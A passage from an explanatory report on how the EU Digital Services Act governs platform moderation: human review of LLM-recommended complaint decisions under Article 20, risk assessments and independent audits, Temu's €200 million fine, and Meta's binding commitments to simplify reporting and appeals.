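Article 20 doesn't define supervision. A reviewer could read the cyclist's complaint and the police letter before deciding, or could approve 200 LLM recommendations with one click. In either case, the company would say that qualified staff had supervised the decision. Even a reviewer who opens every file may follow the LLM's recommendation too readily, as the radiologists did when an AI's suggestion about a mammogram was wrong.

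The number of complaints is low enough for proper review, although companies might argue that their scale makes it impossible. The 165 million complaints in two years come to about 226,000 a day across all platforms. At five minutes each, a day's complaints would take about 19,000 hours to review, or 2,350 people working eight-hour shifts. That is expensive, but an industry of this size can afford it. This is partly because so few users complain, and the cost would rise if complaining were easier.

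A better argument for automation is speed. If an LLM can identify an obviously mistaken removal within a minute, the user gains nothing by waiting two days for a person to agree. Platforms could restore such posts quickly and reserve their reviewers for complaints that the LLM would reject. The Commission and the courts would have to decide whether that satisfies the wording of Article 20.

Companies could also publish how often reviewers disagree with the LLM's recommendation. A rate close to zero could mean that the LLM is very accurate or that reviewers aren't reading the complaints carefully. Adding a few complaints with known answers, as Utah could do with its prescriptions, would help tell these apart.

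### Risks and audits

Article 34 requires the largest services to assess every year how their design and use could spread illegal content, restrict free expression, affect elections or endanger children, among other risks. As part of this assessment, they must examine their moderation systems and take account of regional and linguistic differences. Because the assessment must cover both illegal content and free expression, a company can't meet the requirement by counting only the harmful posts it missed or only the harmless ones it removed.

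A company must also assess these risks before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Meta has handed half of all human reviews to LLMs, which arguably counts as such a feature. Article 35 then requires the company to take reasonable and effective measures against the risks, such as improving how it handles notices or putting more resources into moderation.

It is hard to tell whether a measure was effective. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms* describes a systemic risk report that found platforms' measures were working and cited automated detection and improvements to moderation. Two civil-society groups, Liberties and EPD, are less satisfied. In *From First to Second Iteration*, which examines how platforms assess risks to elections and public debate, they ask platforms to disclose measurable indicators so that outsiders can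 check whether the measures work. Their argument is stronger, since a list of new tools doesn't show that users saw less illegal content.

The Commission has obtained something closer to this from the online marketplace Temu, which it fined €200 million. Temu's action plan commits it to "reliable metrics" of whether its measures reduce the risk of illegal content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). It must also examine the limits of its moderation and how sellers manipulate its features. Temu still has to choose metrics that would reveal a failure. The number of removed listings, for example, can rise because moderation has improved or because sellers are posting more illegal goods.

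Under Article 37, the largest services pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and its fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative opinion. If the opinion is negative or includes comments, the company has a month to adopt a report on what it will change, or to justify not following a recommendation.

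An audit tests whether a company met its legal duties, not whether its users are safe. Publishing an error rate of 0.012%, for example, can meet a duty to report one without showing that users are safe. A demanding auditor could ask how the company chose the formula behind that rate and whether it works for scams and threats as well as for spam. Article 37 gives the auditor a right to the data needed to find out, but gives no such right to ordinary users or researchers.

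### Two clicks instead of eleven

On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made Meta's promises to change its reporting process legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to change how people in the EU report illegal content and contest decisions on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission had preliminarily found in October 2025 that the old process broke the law. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* attributes this finding partly to deceptive designs that could confuse or discourage users.

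Users will be able to reach the reporting form within two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). They will choose a category such as fraud rather than write a legal explanation, and Meta will remove the prompts urging them to consult a lawyer first.

Some people give up at each click when they report content. If 5% give up each time, 90% of users finish a two-click form, 57% finish one with 11 clicks and 36% finish one with 20. With its new form, Meta could therefore receive many more reports next year without any increase in illegal content. Anyone who compares the two years will need to allow for this change, as with the changes in user reports at Whatnot and Bluesky.

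The changes to complaints may be more important. The Commission had found that users couldn't explain why they were appealing or send evidence. With such a system, the cyclist could not have shown anyone the police letter, and a second reviewer would probably have repeated the first one's mistake. Meta will add a text box and let users attach up to three files.

It remains unclear who will read them. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), a German report on the agreement, points out that easier reporting doesn't determine what happens after a report, and that Meta apparently also uses automation to handle complaints. In October, Ströbele Romero had reported in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (2026) that Meta was banning accounts without clear reasons. Martha Dimitratou, founder of Repro Uncensored, told Ströbele Romero that the group had recorded more than 360 cases in EU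 countries in 2026, and that account holders described their attempts to use the Act as largely unsuccessful. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who checks the evidence and what part automation plays, and wants the Commission to press for fixed deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. Article 20 requires only that platforms act in a timely manner and without undue delay.

A Commission spokesperson defended the agreement as the kind of change in design and behaviour that the Act is meant to achieve. The Commission also told Ströbele Romero that it had not found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting by closing this part of the case, and that it could open new proceedings. The Commission is still investigating deceptive advertising on Meta's platforms, and its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* announces a preliminary finding that Meta failed to protect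 users from scam advertisements.
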